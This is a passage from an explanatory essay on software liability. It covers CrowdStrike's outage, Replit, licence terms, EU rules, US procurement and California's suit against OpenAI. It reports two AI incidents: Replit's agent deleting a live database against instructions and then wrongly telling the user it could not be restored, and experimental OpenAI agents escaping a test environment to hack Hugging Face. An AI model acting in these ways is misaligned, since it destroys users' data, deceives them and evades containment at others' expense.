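| 31 July 2025 | $4.66 billion | 20% |
| 31 October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% |

The first two rows come from results published by CrowdStrike (2024, 2025), and the last from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). The first row is close to a pre-outage figure because customers had had only twelve days to react.

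Based on these figures, CrowdStrike added about $940 million of recurring revenue in the year before August 2024 and $800 million in the year after, a drop of $140 million. Without the outage, it might have added more than in the previous year. If growth had stayed at 32 percent, it would have added about $440 million more than it did, though growth had already been slowing before the outage.

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. If CrowdStrike's shortfall lasted five years, the company would have lost between $700 million and $2.2 billion in revenue, or about 13 to 40 percent of that estimate. This rough calculation suggests that customers bore most of the loss.

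Investors' losses didn't last either. CrowdStrike was worth about $83 billion just before the outage and about $235 billion in November 2026. *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes recent growth to customers buying more of their security products from CrowdStrike under a flexible licence. Demand for security has also grown. A new CrowdStrike product that protects companies' AI agents passed $100 million in recurring revenue in its first year, according to 24/7 Wall St. The company might have grown faster without the outage, so its recovery doesn't prove that customers forgave it.

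### Replit after its agent deleted a database

Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing it and had told the agent to make no more changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database.

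Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, Replit began separating the databases agents use for development from those customers rely on, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases adds little friction, since programmers rarely want an agent to experiment on live data.

Replit is a private company, so it has no share price. It reported annualised revenue of about $100 million in June 2025 and $150 million by September. Investors valued it at about $1.2 billion in 2023, $3 billion in September 2025 and $9 billion in early 2026.

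A widely reported accident didn't stop Replit's growth. Most of its customers had lost nothing themselves, demand for coding agents was rising quickly, and the company promised a repair almost at once, which may have kept some customers from leaving. The growth figures don't show how much each of these factors mattered, but the repair suggests that Replit thought ignoring the problem would be worse for business.

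### How licences disclaim liability

Courts could make vendors bear more of their customers' losses. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In the earlier cooldown example, $2,000 of delay would have saved $5,000 a year. A company that left the cooldown off would fail Hand's test, even though it bore only a fifth of the loss.

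Software vendors have mostly avoided liability for faults through their licences. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", excludes lost profits and caps any claim at roughly what the customer paid. In *M. A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor bid $1.95 million too low because of a fault in its bidding software that the vendor already knew about. The Supreme Court of Washington upheld a licence that limited the contractor's claim to the price of the software. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind that software faults usually cause.

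A dispute between CrowdStrike and Delta Air Lines is testing how well such terms protect a vendor. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after the outage and puts its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2 percent of that amount. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its claims, including one for gross negligence, which a contractual cap may not limit. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer.

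### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has decided not to leave software security to contracts. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, wherever they are based. A manufacturer has to:

- release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- check the outside components it uses, including free ones, and keep a list of them;
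- provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years;
- report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident, within 24 hours, and give more detail within 72 hours.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. The other duties on this list apply from 11 December 2027.

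The act regulates some of the safeguards discussed earlier. A company that sells a code editor will have to justify an insecure default to a regulator, even if its users prefer it. The company will also have to know which packages its product contains and report any vulnerability it finds in one to that package's maintainer. The act doesn't require permission prompts or type checkers, and it doesn't cover ordinary bugs such as a wrong delivery date.

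Most developer tools fall into the act's general category, so their makers can assess the products themselves. Container runtimes, which run programs in isolated environments, need an outside assessment. A coding agent that customers download is a product under the act, and the online service behind it may count as part of that product. The act largely excludes services that people use only through a website.

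The highest fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €50 million. If missing safeguards created a 1 percent chance per year of a fine that size, the company should be willing to spend up to €500,000 a year to avoid it. Nobody yet knows the real chance, because regulators can't enforce most of the duties before December 2027.

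Open-source developers feared that early drafts of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would make volunteers legally responsible for code they gave away. The final act exempts people who contribute to projects they don't control, and open-source software that its maker doesn't supply commercially. It also creates a category called open-source stewards, for organisations such as foundations that support software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but regulators can't fine them.

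Under the act, hosting a package on a registry doesn't by itself make the registry responsible for it as a seller, so most of the burden falls on companies that build free packages into their products. This gives those companies a reason to help maintainers fix vulnerabilities, but they could also meet their duties by fixing a private copy or switching to another package.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

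The Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators punish a manufacturer, while the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If a country is late, injured people there generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive.

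The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant establish a defect. Manufacturers cannot use a licence to exclude this liability.

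But the directive protects only natural persons. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately. Someone who loses family photographs because a coding agent deleted them may have a claim, but an online shop that loses its order database the same way still has to rely on its contract. Most losses from developer tools fall on businesses, so the directive will probably matter less to toolmakers than its broad definition of a product suggests.

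Liability affects developer tools indirectly. A company that makes a medical app becomes liable to patients for faults in its code, including faults in free packages it uses. The company may then choose stricter tools or demand better terms from its suppliers, but small suppliers of software components can ask it to waive its right to recover compensation from them.

### US federal purchasing

The US government instead used its power as a customer. After attackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered new security standards for federal suppliers in 2021. From 2024, software producers had to sign a form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They attested, among other things, that they used multi-factor login in their development systems and checked their code for vulnerabilities with automated tools or a similar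 process. Open-source software that agencies downloaded directly was exempt.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version of the requirement, under which suppliers would have submitted evidence for CISA to verify. President Trump cancelled those additions in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew the general requirement, which it said had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments".

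Agencies still have to assess the risks of the software they buy. They may keep using the form or ask for a list of components, so a supplier can face different demands from different agencies. False assurances can also be expensive. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented their security. The risk of such claims gives suppliers a reason to describe their security accurately, but they can also reduce that risk by promising less.

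The 2023 US national cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress has not passed such a law. American vendors that also sell in Europe will still have to meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Many may find it cheaper to maintain one secure version than a separate one for each market, in which case American customers would also benefit from the European rules.

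### California's suit against OpenAI

State governments can still sue, as California did after experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

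California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. Bonta regards the Hugging Face hack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

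One of California's claims is public nuisance, which concerns harm to the community at large. This matters for safeguards because the public never signed a licence, so OpenAI can't rely on a contractual cap on its liability. Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is an objection to what economists call externalities.

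If California wins, the court could specify which safeguards a company needs before it tests such agents. The financial penalty might be harder to set, because experimental models may have earned nothing yet and the profit from skipping a precaution can be far smaller or larger than the harm. A trial could also reveal what the safeguards would have cost and how often their absence led to incidents. Buyers and insurers currently lack this information, and a settlement might keep most of it private.

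The suit hasn't established any of this yet. It also concerns OpenAI's conduct during testing, so it may have little relevance to a vendor whose released coding agent damages a customer's files. Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI, over ChatGPT's alleged role in deaths and violence, includes negligence and strict liability claims (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). A ruling on those claims might be more relevant to ordinary products.

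### Do such rules make software safer?

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) gives some support to the budget office's complaint about paperwork. In a sample of 2,386 American healthcare organisations, those that invested in security before suffering a breach had fewer failures later, but the investments worked better when they were voluntary than when regulators required them. Perhaps organisations that invested voluntarily chose measures that suited them, while the others bought whatever satisfied the rule. Some companies also choose code scanners just to satisfy a rule.

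Rules that require companies to disclose failures may work better than rules that require documentation. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used differences in when American states passed breach-notification laws to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. The effect is modest, and software vulnerabilities differ from stolen personal data, but it gives some reason to expect more from the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties than from its documentation requirements.

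The burden on small companies is a more serious concern. If preparing the documents for a product costs €50,000, that is 10 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns €500,000, and almost nothing for Microsoft. The act lets most companies assess their own products and spares small ones from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to do the work. Volunteers are exempt, although a maintainer who starts charging for a package may lose the exemption.

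Evidence from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, suggests that regulation can benefit large vendors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that websites used. In the week after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these vendors, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated because websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. A company that fears liability for its suppliers' faults might similarly prefer a well-known toolmaker to an unknown one with a better product.

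Shared tools could reduce that advantage. GitHub already generates a list of a project's components for free, so a small company doesn't have to compile one by hand. The company still has to investigate the vulnerabilities in those components, and it becomes a little more dependent on GitHub.
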